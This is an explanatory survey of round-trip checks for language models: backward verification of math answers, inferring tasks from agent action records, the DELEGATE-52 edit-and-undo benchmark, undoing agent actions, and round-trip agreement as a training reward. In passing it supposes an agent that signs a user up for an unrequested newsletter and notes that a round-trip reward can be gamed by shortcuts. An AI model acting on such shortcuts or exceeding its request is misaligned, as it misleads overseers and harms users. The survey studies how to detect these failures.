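Mathematics problems make it easier to see which mistakes recovery catches, because every answer is clearly right or wrong. In *RCoT*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT solve a word problem, rebuild the problem from its solution, and compare the two versions. In one problem, a bridge holds 5,000 pounds, the truck and driver weigh 3,755, and each box weighs 15. ChatGPT assumed the boxes weighed 16 pounds and answered 77 boxes instead of 83. A problem rebuilt from that solution will contain 16-pound boxes, and the difference exposes the error. The system then tells ChatGPT what it got wrong and has it try again.

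On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this check raised accuracy from 79.0% to 82.0%. Xue and colleagues had ChatGPT break the original and rebuilt problems into lists of conditions and check each condition separately. When ChatGPT compared the two problems as wholes instead, accuracy fell to 74.2%, lower than with no check. In one case it missed that the original problem put only eggs into groups of three, while the rebuilt one grouped eggs, bananas and marbles together.

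Xue and colleagues also sorted 100 of ChatGPT's wrong answers by cause and counted how many their method explained.

| Cause of the wrong answer | Cases | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked a condition | 6 | 5 |
| Made up a condition | 31 | 16 |
| Misread the question | 8 | 5 |
| Calculation, logic and other errors | 55 | 0 |

As in the Australia example, if ChatGPT uses 15-pound boxes but divides wrongly, its solution still contains every condition of the problem, so the problem can be rebuilt perfectly. The method found 26 of the 45 errors that came from misreading the problem and none of the other 55.

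Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification* by giving the backward step only the final answer from the solution. Their method, FOBAR, hides one number in the problem and has the model work it out from that answer. One problem states that three consecutive odd numbers add up to 69 and asks for the smallest. In 40 attempts, a model gave the correct answer, 21, 16 times and answered 23 the other 24 times, so a majority vote would choose 23. Jiang and colleagues then replaced 69 with $x$. The model calculated $x = 69$ in all ten attempts when given the answer 21, and 75 every time when given 23.

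FOBAR combines both kinds of evidence. For each candidate answer $A$, it multiplies the share of forward attempts that gave the answer, $P_F$, by its share of the successful recoveries, $P_B$, and takes the square root:

$$\text{score}(A) \propto \sqrt{P_F(A) \times P_B(A)}$$

In the example, 21 scores $\sqrt{0.4 \times 1} \approx 0.63$ and 23 scores almost zero.

The same method works on a question about the capital of Australia. The backward model is given the city and the question "What is the capital of $x$?", with the country hidden, and has to recover $x$. If the city is Canberra, $x$ is Australia, but if it is Sydney, the correct solution is New South Wales, which doesn't match the original question. The check fails if the backward model also treats Sydney as the national capital, because it will then recover "Australia" and the wrong answer will pass.

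Wrong answers often pass the check, even in mathematics. Averaged over six sets of problems, models recovered the hidden number only about twice as often from a right answer as from a wrong one, so one successful recovery is weak evidence that an answer is right. The method also can't help when none of the forward attempts is right. With one set of prompts, majority voting by GPT-3.5 got 505 problems wrong, and for 211 of these none of the attempts was right. FOBAR reduced the number of wrong answers to 451.

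The gains over majority voting shrank as models improved. With ordinary step-by-step prompts, average accuracy rose from 81.4% to 83.5% for text-davinci-003, from 85.5% to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and from 91.1% to 91.4% for GPT-4. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but it still matters what the backward step is given. With the whole solution, it can check how the model read the problem, while with only the final answer it can also check the calculation.

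### Inferring a task from recorded actions

An agent that books flights or changes settings leaves a record of clicks and typed text. A backward model could infer the task from that record, and a mismatch between the inferred task and the user's request would be a warning. The best available figures come from records of people using websites and phones, so they are only a rough guide to how well the check would work on AI agents.

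*Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Efros and colleagues, 2024) proposed the task of inferring a user's goal from their actions on screen, and a way to judge whether two descriptions of a goal mean the same thing. In *Small Models, Big Results* (Cohen, Halpern and colleagues, 2025), a small Gemini model first summarised each screen and action, and a second model inferred the request from the summaries. For scoring, another model split the real and inferred requests into single facts, such as "book a flight", "to Los Angeles" and "on Friday". On websites, 81% of the inferred facts were in the real request, and the model recovered 75% of the facts in the real request. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.75 for websites and 0.63 for Android phones.

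Part of the shortfall comes from information that the record doesn't contain. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a person asked to "Delete all emails from sender X" when that sender had sent none. The person did exactly what was asked, but nothing in the record shows that deleting was the aim. For 100 of the phone records, the researchers also had experts write descriptions of the task. The model scored 0.60 against the original requests and 0.70 against the experts' descriptions. People disagree too. In the earlier work by Berkovitch and colleagues, two human descriptions of the same record matched only 80% of the time for websites and 76% for phones. A tester who treated every mismatch as a failure would therefore raise many false alarms.

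Everyday phone use is harder still. *Act2Intention* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) used logs from 90 people who wrote down what they were doing when they switched between apps. Models received a continuous stream of actions and had to divide it into tasks and name each one. Scores measured how similar in meaning each inferred task was to the person's own statement, with a maximum of 1, so they don't show what share of tasks matched. Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.17 to 0.32, and small open models trained on the data scored 0.47 to 0.50. The trained models divided the stream almost perfectly, so poor division explains little of their remaining errors. Their overlap with the participants' exact wording also rose about tenfold or more in most cases, which suggests that part of the improvement came from learning how participants phrase things.

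Developers also use inferred tasks to train agents, but a method that works well for training can work badly for checking. *OS-Genesis* (2024) has a model explore an app before writing the instructions. A click that opens a menu is first described as "click the dropdown to display options" and then made part of a larger task, such as "configure application settings". The prompt in *HATS* (2026), which also produces training data, has the model pick out a sensible sequence of steps and remove any that are redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary.

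Discarding steps that seem irrelevant produces clean training examples, but in a check it would remove the evidence of actions the user didn't request. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight, and the agent books it and also signs the user up for a newsletter. If the backward model discards the newsletter signup as irrelevant, it infers "book a flight", which matches the request perfectly. To catch the extra action, the tester would have to check which part of the request each action in the record served.

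## What happens when a model is asked to undo its own edits?

After one edit and its reversal, a strong model usually recovers most of the document, but the losses add up over a series of edits. In the test by Laban and colleagues, three leading models of early 2026 lost an average of a quarter of the content over ten round trips. The test is good evidence of how well models preserve a document, but much weaker evidence of whether they edit it correctly.

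### How the test works

Laban and colleagues' benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments in 52 professional fields. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and usually five to ten edits, each paired with an undo instruction. It also contains 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that the model doesn't need. For the Hack Club ledger, these include the organisation's expense policy and its chart of accounts.

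A relay runs as follows:

1. Give the model the document and an edit instruction.
2. In a new session, give it the edited document and the undo instruction.
3. Compare the reconstruction with the original, using a parser written for that type of document.
4. Start again from the reconstruction with a different edit, until the document has been through ten round trips.

The parser always compares the latest version with the first one, so damage from an early trip stays in the score unless a later step repairs it. When an environment has fewer than ten edits, as most do, the relay repeats them in a new order. Laban and colleagues count each step as one interaction, so ten round trips make 20 interactions.

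The researchers checked that each parser responds in proportion to the damage. If someone deletes 20 of 100 payments from a ledger, the score must be no higher than 0.80. They also ran every pair of instructions five times with each of two OpenAI models, GPT 5.2 and GPT 5 Mini. When both models scored below 80%, another model classified the cause as a fault in the parser, a fault in the instructions or a real failure. The researchers then repaired the parser, and rewrote or deleted the faulty instructions. This should remove many false alarms but not false passes, because an edit that models can pass without doing it properly scores high and never triggers the inspection.

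### Splitting the ledger and merging it again

One Hack Club edit splits the ledger by expense category and then merges it again. Suppose two of the payments, for a train ticket and a pizza order, were both made on 3 March.

| What goes wrong in the split | Ledger after a correct merge | Caught? |
|---|---|---|
| The model leaves the pizza out of every file | The pizza is missing | Yes |
| The model changes the price of the ticket | The price is wrong | Yes |
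| The model puts the ticket in the food file | Same as the original | No |

A treasurer would probably care most about the last mistake, since the split was meant to show how much went on food and how much on travel. But merging removes the division into files, and with it the evidence of the mistake.

The split can also lose the original order, because the dates don't show whether the ticket or the pizza came first. The benchmark's design rules therefore require a record of the original order for every edit that splits or merges a document.

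With such records, the backward step doesn't require guessing, but the forward step includes extra work that the user didn't ask for, and a mistake in the list can lower the score even if the edited document is perfect. A record that stores more than the order can instead hide mistakes in the edited document. If the bookkeeper's model rounded every amount to whole euros and saved the exact dollar amounts in another file, the backward step could copy the dollars from that file and restore the ledger even if every euro amount was wrong.

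Laban and colleagues don't give separate scores for edits with and without records. In their analysis of 14,973 single round trips by GPT 5.2, edits that involved splitting and merging scored lower than others, so the records don't seem to have made those edits easy. The correlation was only −0.08, though, so this feature explains less than 1% of the variation in scores.

### Scores after ten round trips

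The table shows six of the 19 models. A large failure is a single round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | After 1 round trip | After 5 | After 10 | Relays with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61% |
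| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The average over all 19 models was about 50. Python code was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models finishing with essentially no loss. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for delegated work in a field if it still scores at least 98 after ten round trips. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, was ready in 11 of the 52 fields. In single round trips by GPT 5.2, documents with a lot of repeated structure came back in slightly better condition, and those closer to ordinary prose in slightly worse condition.

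The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so models released since March 2026 probably score higher than the ones reported here.

Results from a single round trip can be misleading. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) were almost level after one trip but ended nearly 16 points apart. GPT 5 had fewer large failures on the first trip, in 15% of relays compared with 18% for Kimi K2.5, but it had more on later trips, and they lowered its score more.

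Other effects are small after one trip but grow over ten. Removing the irrelevant papers raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one trip, but by 6.3 points after ten. In a separate experiment on five types of document, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 after one trip with documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 with documents of 10,000. After ten trips, the scores were 91.4 and 59.9. A bookkeeper who tests a model with one edit to a short ledger will therefore learn little about how it handles a year of accounts.

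### How the losses compound

If GPT 5.4 lost the same share of what remained on every trip, its first score would predict its last:

$$0.943^{10} \approx 0.56$$

GPT 5.4 kept 0.715 of the content, more than the formula predicted. Kimi K2.5 beat its prediction by much more, keeping 0.641 against a predicted 0.39, and GPT 5 by less, keeping 0.483 against 0.41. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content on its first round trip, 3.2% of the remainder on its fifth and 0.8% on its tenth.

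One reason is that documents differ. Suppose half the documents lose nothing on any trip and the other half lose 11.4% every time. The average after one trip is 0.943, as before. After ten trips, it is

$$\frac{1 + 0.886^{10}}{2} \approx 0.65$$

Easy documents keep the average score up over repeated round trips, and difficult ones have less left to lose after each trip. Predicting later losses from the average loss on one trip therefore tends to overestimate them, even if the model doesn't change.

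Repeating edits also affects scores. The environments average about seven edits each, so the last few trips usually repeat earlier ones. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition by running relays that used the same edit ten times. GPT 5.4 scored 87.1 at the end of these relays, compared with 66.9 for mixed edits on the same sample of documents. Once a model has put a document into a form it can reproduce, it seems to do little further damage when it gets the same request again. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits per document would have produced lower scores than those they published.

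The losses don't stop altogether as the edits are repeated. In relays extended to 50 round trips, GPT 5.4's score fell to 58.7, and the score of GPT 4.1, an older model, fell to 33.3.

These figures also need careful interpretation because half of the steps are reversals, and few people convert a ledger to euros and back ten times. If the forward and backward steps do equal damage, GPT 5.4 loses about 2.9% per step on the first round trip, since $\sqrt{0.943} \approx 0.971$. But the score covers only the whole trip, so we can't tell from it whether the damage is equal.

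### A few large failures

Most of the damage behind GPT 5.4's average score of 71.5 comes from a few bad round trips, rather than a little damage to every document. Laban and colleagues say in their main text that large failures account for about 80% of the total loss, and their breakdown by model ranges from 80.9% for GPT 5.4 to 97.0% for the weakest model.

About 55% of GPT 5.4's relays had at least one large failure, and those relays lost about 48 points each to such failures. Smaller drops lowered scores by only about six points per relay on average. So most documents end up either in fairly good condition or seriously damaged, and few are close to the average. A user who checks two or three edits and finds nothing wrong may not have reached the bad one yet.

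The kind of damage also depends on the model. In the 38 fields where counting items made sense, Laban and colleagues divided the loss into missing and altered content. Suppose a ledger of 100 payments comes back with 95 and scores 0.80. The five missing payments explain 0.05 of the loss, and the other 0.15 counts as alteration. By this method, deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss for two of the weakest models and only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. The method undercounts deletion when a model drops five payments and invents five others, because the total stays the same.

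This makes a stronger model's errors harder to catch by eye. A reader will readily notice that a ledger has shrunk by a third, but can easily miss a few wrong amounts in one of the right length.

### Did the models attempt the edits?

These scores would be misleading if models often returned the document unchanged. Laban and colleagues therefore had GPT 5.4 judge 12,409 single steps, taken from all the models and five ranges of round-trip score. The judge was given the instruction and the document before and after each step, and sorted the step into one of eight categories.

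It found that the models had fully or partly carried out the instruction in 93.8% of the steps. They returned the input unchanged, returned nothing or produced unrelated text in 3.0% of the steps, or 1.7% for the ten best models. Even among steps where the round trip scored below 20, the models had attempted the edit in 82.3%.

This is good evidence against the simplest explanation of high scores, that the models copied their input. It also shows that low scores usually came from failed attempts. The 93.8% figure applies only to this sample, which Laban and colleagues balanced across the score ranges, so it isn't the rate for the whole benchmark.

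The judge marked an instruction "fully executed" if the model attempted all of it, even if the edits contained errors. A ledger converted at 0.8 euros to the dollar when the instruction said 0.9 would count as fully executed, and so would a split that filed the train ticket under food. Laban and colleagues chose this standard because they had found in a small trial that attempts were easier to judge than correctness.

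Partial attempts are a bigger concern than copying. They made up 16.7% of the steps, and Laban and colleagues acknowledge that a half-finished edit is probably easier to reverse, which would inflate the scores. Even among round trips that scored 98 or more, the judge classified 9.5% of the steps as only partly done. That figure pools forward and backward steps, so it isn't exactly the share of near-perfect trips in which the user would have received an unfinished edit, but that share could well be around a tenth. It also excludes finished edits with mistakes that reverse cleanly. Counting those would require grading the edited documents from a sample of high-scoring trips.

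*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that carry out complex document tasks, checks the edited document directly instead of reversing the edit. To test the automatic checks, a computer science PhD candidate reviewed 128 of their verdicts, using the instruction, source files and output to assess whether the agent had completed the requested edits and preserved everything else. Checking the document directly covers both parts of the user's request, but it requires specifying in advance what each task should produce.

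After its DELEGATE-52 paper attracted wide attention, Microsoft clarified what the scores mean. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* says that the measure of corruption "did not include task completion or user satisfaction". It reports that strong models lost roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions, and under 1% for Python. In IT Brew's *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?*, Laban similarly describes the test as a way to expose failures over many edits and says the errors "do not reflect business outcomes".

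The clarification is fair, since a model with a low score could still satisfy its users if it damaged only parts of the document that nobody needed.

### Could a simpler comparison replace the parsers?

Writing 52 parsers is a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues tested whether general-purpose measures would give similar scores. They compared how each measure and the parsers ranked 9,851 reconstructions, using a correlation that is 1 when the two rankings are identical.

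The best substitute was GPT 5.4, which rated the similarity of the two documents from 0 to 100 and had a correlation of 0.634 with the parsers' scores. But many of these cases were easy, because a reconstruction that is empty or half the right length is obviously bad. Among the roughly 4,600 reconstructions within 20% of the original's length, the correlation fell to 0.474, which means GPT 5.4's ratings explained about 22% of the variation in the parsers' scores. Measures of overlapping text reached about 0.40. BERTScore, which had done much better than word overlap on single translated sentences, was the worst at 0.284, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens.

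The measures also failed in different ways. Text overlap gave low scores to documents the model had only reformatted. The judging models tended to give scores that were too high, because a ledger with a few wrong amounts looks almost exactly like the original. *WordEval* (2026), a benchmark for editing Word documents, also warns that comparing surface text or screenshots misses failures.

This comparison assumes the parsers are correct, so it can't show that they are. A parser that ignored the notes beside each payment would give a perfect score to a ledger with every note missing. The deletion tests and the manual repairs are the main reasons to trust the parsers. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of running a round trip and asking a chatbot whether the two versions match, particularly because the large failures in stronger models tend to be alterations rather than deletions.

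### Do tools help?

In the main experiment, the models had to write out the whole edited document. A person editing a ledger would leave most lines untouched, and a model with suitable tools could do the same. Laban and colleagues therefore gave four OpenAI models tools to read, write and delete files and to run Python code, but all four did worse with the tools than without them.

| Model | Without tools | With tools | Edits made by running code |
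|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 45% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 63.4 | 39% |
| GPT 5.1 | 60.5 | 52.1 | 15% |
| GPT 4.1 | 49.5 | 40.4 | 10% |

The programmer Simon Willison was suspicious of this result in a Hacker News comment on the paper. Willison argued that having a model read a file and then write the whole file again is "just round-tripping with an extra step". Willison considers commands that replace or insert specific text essential, because they leave the rest of the file alone. Microsoft also cautions that the setup did not represent production systems, which can add checks and specialised tools, but it gives no scores for such a system.

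The table offers some support for this objection. The two models that ran code most often lost about three points by using tools, while the two that mostly rewrote files lost eight or nine. GPT 5.4's disadvantage with tools shrank from 5.1 points after the first round trip to 3.2 by the tenth, so the tools didn't make its losses build up faster. These results suggest that how a model uses its tools matters more than whether it has them, but they cover only four models from one company.

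Better editing commands would probably help most with small local changes. Many DELEGATE-52 edits reorganise the whole document, for example by splitting a ledger into files, and replacing one string at a time is a poor way to do that. Short replacements can also change the wrong text. NWQuantum's *Bridging intent and execution in agentic systems* describes how this happens when the same fragment occurs in several places in a program. In a ledger, an instruction to replace "12.15" could change the wrong payment. Requiring the model to identify whole lines or more of the surrounding text substantially reduced such errors.

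### Images

Laban and colleagues also tried the relay on six photographs with nine image-editing models. The best model scored 63.2 after one round trip. After ten, the top two scored about 30, far below the best language models.

The comparison with text overstates the image models' failures, because several of the image edits have no exact inverse. One edit turns the leaves in a photograph to autumn colours, and the instruction for undoing it is to make them a more spring-like green. Even a perfect editor couldn't know which green the leaves had been. Another edit replaces chicken with salmon, and the new picture doesn't show what the chicken looked like. The text edits avoid this problem because they include records of the original, but in these tests the image model received only the current image and the instruction.

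The similarity function adds to the problem because half of the score measures structure and the other half compares overall colour and individual pixels, so a convincing chicken of a different shape loses points. The scale is also hard to compare with the text scores. In the researchers' calibration, a photograph turned black and white scores 60 to 80, although every object is still there. A score of 30 still indicates that the picture changed a great deal, and the published examples show visible deterioration from all nine models. It is unclear how much of the deterioration better editing could have prevented.

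### Undoing actions in software

Undoing a change is harder for an agent that works in other software. An edited document contains most of the information needed to reverse the edit, but the result of an action often doesn't. If an agent changes a folder's access from "finance team" to "everyone", for example, the new setting doesn't show what the old one was. An agent told to undo the change has to guess unless the earlier setting was recorded.

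In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five levels of reversibility for agents' actions and classify 536 agent tools. In experiments with files, databases and web browsers, they found that recovery depends on what the system saved beforehand and on what has changed since. If a colleague has edited a file since the agent did, restoring the old copy removes the colleague's work along with the agent's mistake.

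They also built a guard that uses the classification to decide when an agent needs approval. The guard would have stopped the action responsible in all 29 recorded runs where an attack succeeded and they could trace that action. A simpler rule that only separates reading from writing would have stopped it in 18. The guard added nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. The labels are less certain, since only 75 of the 148 ratings that a reviewer approved matched the ones in the registry.

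Some actions have no inverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) calls an action *compensable* if nothing can reverse it exactly but a further action can leave things in an acceptable state. If an agent has emailed the wrong invoice to a client, it can send a correction, but the client has still seen the first one. A round-trip check would give even the best possible response a low score, because the outbox now contains two messages instead of none.

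Developers have mostly worked on making recovery possible rather than measuring how well a model can reverse its own work. *POLAR* (2026) describes two examples. SagaLLM prepares a compensating action for each step when it builds a workflow, and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS keeps a list of the actions its agents have taken, which an "Undo Agent" uses to reverse them.

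*AgentRewind* (2026) instead saves checkpoints while an agent works, and the agent can choose one to return to. The system then restores the software environment and the agent's context, and keeps a short note of what the agent learned from the failed attempt. This is safer for a user than asking a model to reconstruct the earlier state, because the model doesn't have to rewrite anything. But it can't serve as a round-trip check, because a checkpoint made before the euro conversion restores the same dollar ledger whether the model converted the amounts correctly, used the wrong rate or deleted half the payments.

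## Can round-trip agreement serve as a reward?

Round-trip agreement can serve as a reward when the model already does the task fairly well. Training with this reward has raised accuracy in translation, chemistry and web search, and for search agents it worked about as well as training on correct answers. But the round-trip score can rise much faster than accuracy, and rewarding agreement alone doesn't ensure that the model does the intended task.

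### Why dual learning also rewards fluency

Translation systems used to need tens of millions of translated sentence pairs. Xia, He and colleagues (2016), in *Dual Learning for Machine Translation*, wanted to train on ordinary untranslated text instead, by having two translators teach each other. When the English-to-French translator turns an English sentence $x$ into a French sentence $y$, it receives the reward

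$$r = \alpha \log P_{\text{French}}(y) + (1-\alpha) \log P(x \mid y)$$

The first term measures fluency as the log-probability of the French sentence $y$ under a frozen language model trained only on French text. The second term measures how likely the French-to-English translator is to produce the original English sentence $x$ from $y$. That translator is also trained to recover $x$ from $y$. The same procedure then runs from French sentences, with the roles swapped.

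Without the first term, the reward wouldn't require $y$ to be French. The two translators could, for example, use English words spelt backwards. The French language model discourages this by giving such text a very low probability. But the language model, like the discriminator for the zebra pictures, checks only that the output looks right, so it can't detect translators that consistently swap "hot" and "cold".

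Xia and colleagues set $\alpha$ to only 0.005. At that weight, a French sentence that is 20,000 times less probable than another loses about 0.05 points, and a 5% higher chance of recovering the English makes up for it. The fluency term therefore can't have mattered much except when translations were nearly tied. Training on human translations probably did more to keep the French correct. Both translators trained on them before dual learning began, and they made up half of each batch at the start of dual learning, before their share gradually fell to zero.

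The table shows BLEU scores for the version that started from 1.2 million translated pairs.

| Training | English to French | French to English | Round trip from English | Round trip from French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated pairs only | 25.3 | 22.3 | 28.3 | 32.6 |
| With added back-translations | 25.6 | 23.2 | 30.1 | 34.5 |
| Dual learning | 28.7 | 27.5 | 48.9 | 50.4 |

A French-to-English translation system trained with dual learning matched an ordinary system trained on ten times as many sentence pairs. But round-trip scores rose much more than translation scores did, by 18 to 21 points compared with 3 to 5.

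In one of the paper's examples, the reconstruction as a whole moved closer to the original even though a word in the French translation got worse. In the original sentence, the majority of growth will come from "liquefied natural gas schemes in Australia". Dual learning changed the French for "schemes" from "systèmes" to "régimes", which usually means political regimes, diets or pension schemes. Both words were translated back as "systems", so the worse word choice isn't visible in the English. The reconstruction improved partly because the new French followed the English wording, with "La majorité" in place of the equally good "La plus grande partie".

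Dual learning was still in use in 2018, when *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* combined two forms of it, one for untranslated text and one for translated pairs.

### What GRPO reinforces

Most of the recent systems use *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same prompt. Suppose the bookkeeper's model converts one ledger four times, and the round trips score 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the standard deviation:

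$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.141, so the results, called *advantages*, are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the first ledger, which scored 0.9, more likely and the last one less likely. It does this whether the first ledger was the most careful conversion or one in which the model left most of the amounts in dollars.

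Because of the division, scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same advantages. When the answers are about equally good, chance differences in the backward step therefore affect training as much as real differences would. If all four answers score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. So once every answer uses the same shortcut, the reward no longer discourages it.

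GRPO also limits how fast the model changes. It gives no extra credit for raising an answer's probability by more than a set amount in one update, often 20%. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from an earlier version of itself, whether the model has learned a shortcut or improved.

In related work, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) use such a penalty in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* to train models to give the same answers in different languages. They prove that the best trade-off comes from multiplying the original model's probability for each answer by a power of the probability it gets from a round trip through another language. An answer that the original model would never give therefore stays impossible, however consistent it would be. More consistency didn't always bring much more accuracy. On a test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-14B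 became 10.6 points more consistent and 9.6 points more accurate in languages other than English, while Aya-Expanse-8B gained 5.3 points in consistency and only 0.5 in accuracy.

### Training the backward step or the forward step

*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) applied GRPO mainly to languages with few translated texts, such as Central Aymara, Wolof and Dyula. It used two small versions of NLLB, a translation model that covers 200 languages. The model translates an English sentence four ways, then translates each version back four ways. The reward is chrF++, which mainly measures how many short strings of characters the English reconstruction shares with the original.

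This reward trains the backward step, but the same model translates in both directions, so learning to read Wolof can also help it write Wolof. As in Cycle-Instruct, the forward step receives no reward, so the model has less incentive to make its output easy to reverse.

The table compares the forward translations with human ones, using chrF++ averaged over six languages.

| Training | 600 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
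|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| Round trip, learning to copy out the original sentence | 35.2 | 37.2 |
| Round trip with GRPO | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Back-translation | 36.2 | 38.4 |

GRPO gained about three points, but ordinary training on the same round trips gained more than half of that. Back-translation did equally well, but it needs text in Wolof or Dyula, while the round trip needs only English text, which is far easier to find.

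Attia and Fikri recognised that the model might write nonsense in the intermediate translation, so they had separate language models score the translations for fluency. Fluency improved in five of the six languages and fell very slightly in Bhojpuri. Fluent translations could still be wrong. In one Friulian example, the speaker in the English sentence keeps dog treats on hand. The original model wrote that the speaker keeps "houses" handy, and the trained model wrote "bells" for the dogs.

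Kong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the forward step instead. They worked with chemistry models that read and write molecules as strings of characters, such as "CCO" for ethanol. One pair of opposite tasks is describing a molecule and producing a molecule from a description. The other is predicting a reaction's product and working out which ingredients would make a given product (*retrosynthesis*).

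The backward model is a frozen copy of the model as it was before training. It doesn't write a reconstruction. The reward is the average log-probability that it gives to the original:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_{\text{frozen}}(x_i \mid x_{<i}, y)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th of the original's $L$ tokens, and $x_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. This takes less compute than generating a reconstruction. RTMol, a similar method that does generate one, reached about the same accuracy but took 9 hours 14 minutes to train on the same hardware, compared with 5 hours 37 minutes for this method.

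Agreement again rose more than accuracy. When the model ChemDFM predicted a reaction's product and then worked back to the ingredients, it recovered them exactly 54.7% of the time before training and 82.1% afterwards. On another collection of reactions, its accuracy rose from 55.9% to 60.1%. In retrosynthesis without labelled examples, its exact matches fell from 17.1% to 15.1%, although its proposals became more similar to the reference answers on average. A product can have several valid sets of ingredients, and this reward favours the set from which the backward model can most easily predict the product.

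The descriptions improved the most, from 0.286 to 0.447 on a measure of word overlap with the reference descriptions. Before training, the model described one molecule only as "a triglyceride". Afterwards it named the acid attached to the glycerol, which makes the molecule much easier to rebuild. It also called the molecule a metabolite of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a claim Kong and colleagues count as an error. A false detail like this may reduce the reward only slightly if the rest of the description identifies the molecule. The same problem arises when researchers train descriptions of a model's internal activations this way.

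Some of this improvement didn't depend on the round trip. Kong and colleagues also tried rewarding ChemDFM simply for confidence in its own output. That raised the description score to 0.390, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the gain.

### Rewarding a search without checking the answer

A search agent answers a question by running several searches and reading the results. Developers usually train such agents on questions with known answers. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a project from Meta and UCLA, trained them on the questions alone.

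Suppose a user asks for the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. A good agent finds that the architect is Adrian Smith, that Smith was born in Chicago, and that Chicago has about 2.7 million people. Someone who read only a record of these steps could infer the question. If the agent instead looks up the birthplace of the building's chief structural engineer, it finds Fulton, Missouri, and the reader would probably infer a different question. If it stops after finding Chicago, the reader can't tell from the record that the user asked for the population.

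The training works as follows:

1. The agent runs up to four searches and then answers.
2. A program deletes the final answer from the record and masks the names in the search queries, for example by replacing "Burj Khalifa" with a tag for places. The search results stay as they are.
3. A frozen model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, infers the question from this record. Its instructions are to write "N/A" if the results don't identify the masked names or don't support the queries.
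4. Another frozen model measures how similar in meaning the original and the inferred question are, and this similarity is the reward.
5. GRPO compares five records for each question.

The masks and the missing answer form an information bottleneck, which makes it harder for the agent to earn a reward just by repeating the question.

The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions, each of which comes with correct answers for grading.

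| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, best prompting method | 0.486 | 0.461 | 0.607 |
| Reward from a model that judges the search and the answer | 0.580 | 0.579 | 0.624 |
| Round-trip reward | 0.606 | 0.636 | 0.662 |
| Reward for matching the correct answer | 0.601 | 0.649 | 0.649 |

As a reward, round-trip agreement did about as well as the correct answers, but the evidence that it can do better is weak. With Qwen2.5-7B, its small lead comes from Bamboogle, a set of only 125 questions, and the two methods are level on the other six sets. With Qwen3-32B, its lead over the judging model comes from TriviaQA, where the agent trained with the judge did unusually badly. On five of the other six sets, that agent did equally well or better.

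An and colleagues also had two of the models write long research reports, which another model graded against detailed rubrics. The agents trained with the round-trip reward scored 14% and 20% higher than those trained on correct answers. The correct answers were short facts, so learning to match them may have prepared the agents poorly for writing reports.

To test the bottleneck, they trained Qwen2.5-7B with four versions of the record.

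| What the backward model received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Search results, queries and final answer | 0.561 |
| Search results and queries | 0.545 |
| Search results only | 0.584 |
| Search results and masked queries | 0.606 |

With unmasked queries, a backward model can often reconstruct the question even when the search results are useless. Good and bad searches then get similar rewards, and GRPO magnifies whatever small differences remain. Masked queries work better than no queries, probably because a phrase like "Who is the architect of" still shows which fact the agent wanted.

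The case for deleting the final answer is weaker. With unmasked queries, accuracy was slightly higher when the backward model received the answer. An and colleagues don't report a run that combines masked queries with the final answer, so their results don't show how much the deletion helped.

### Why can accuracy rise anyway?

The reward doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right, because the backward model never receives that answer. In one of the paper's high-reward examples, the agent is asked who lived longer, George Adomian or Edward Keonjian. It found that Keonjian lived from 1909 to 1999 and Adomian from 1922 to 1996. The reward would have been the same if the agent had then given the wrong answer, "Adomian".

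Accuracy can still rise because an agent that finds the right evidence usually answers correctly. Suppose an agent finds the evidence for half of its questions, and gets 85% of those right and 15% of the others. Its accuracy is

$$0.5 \times 0.85 + 0.5 \times 0.15 = 0.50$$

If training raises the share with evidence to 65%, and the agent becomes no better at using it, accuracy rises to

$$0.65 \times 0.85 + 0.35 \times 0.15 = 0.605$$

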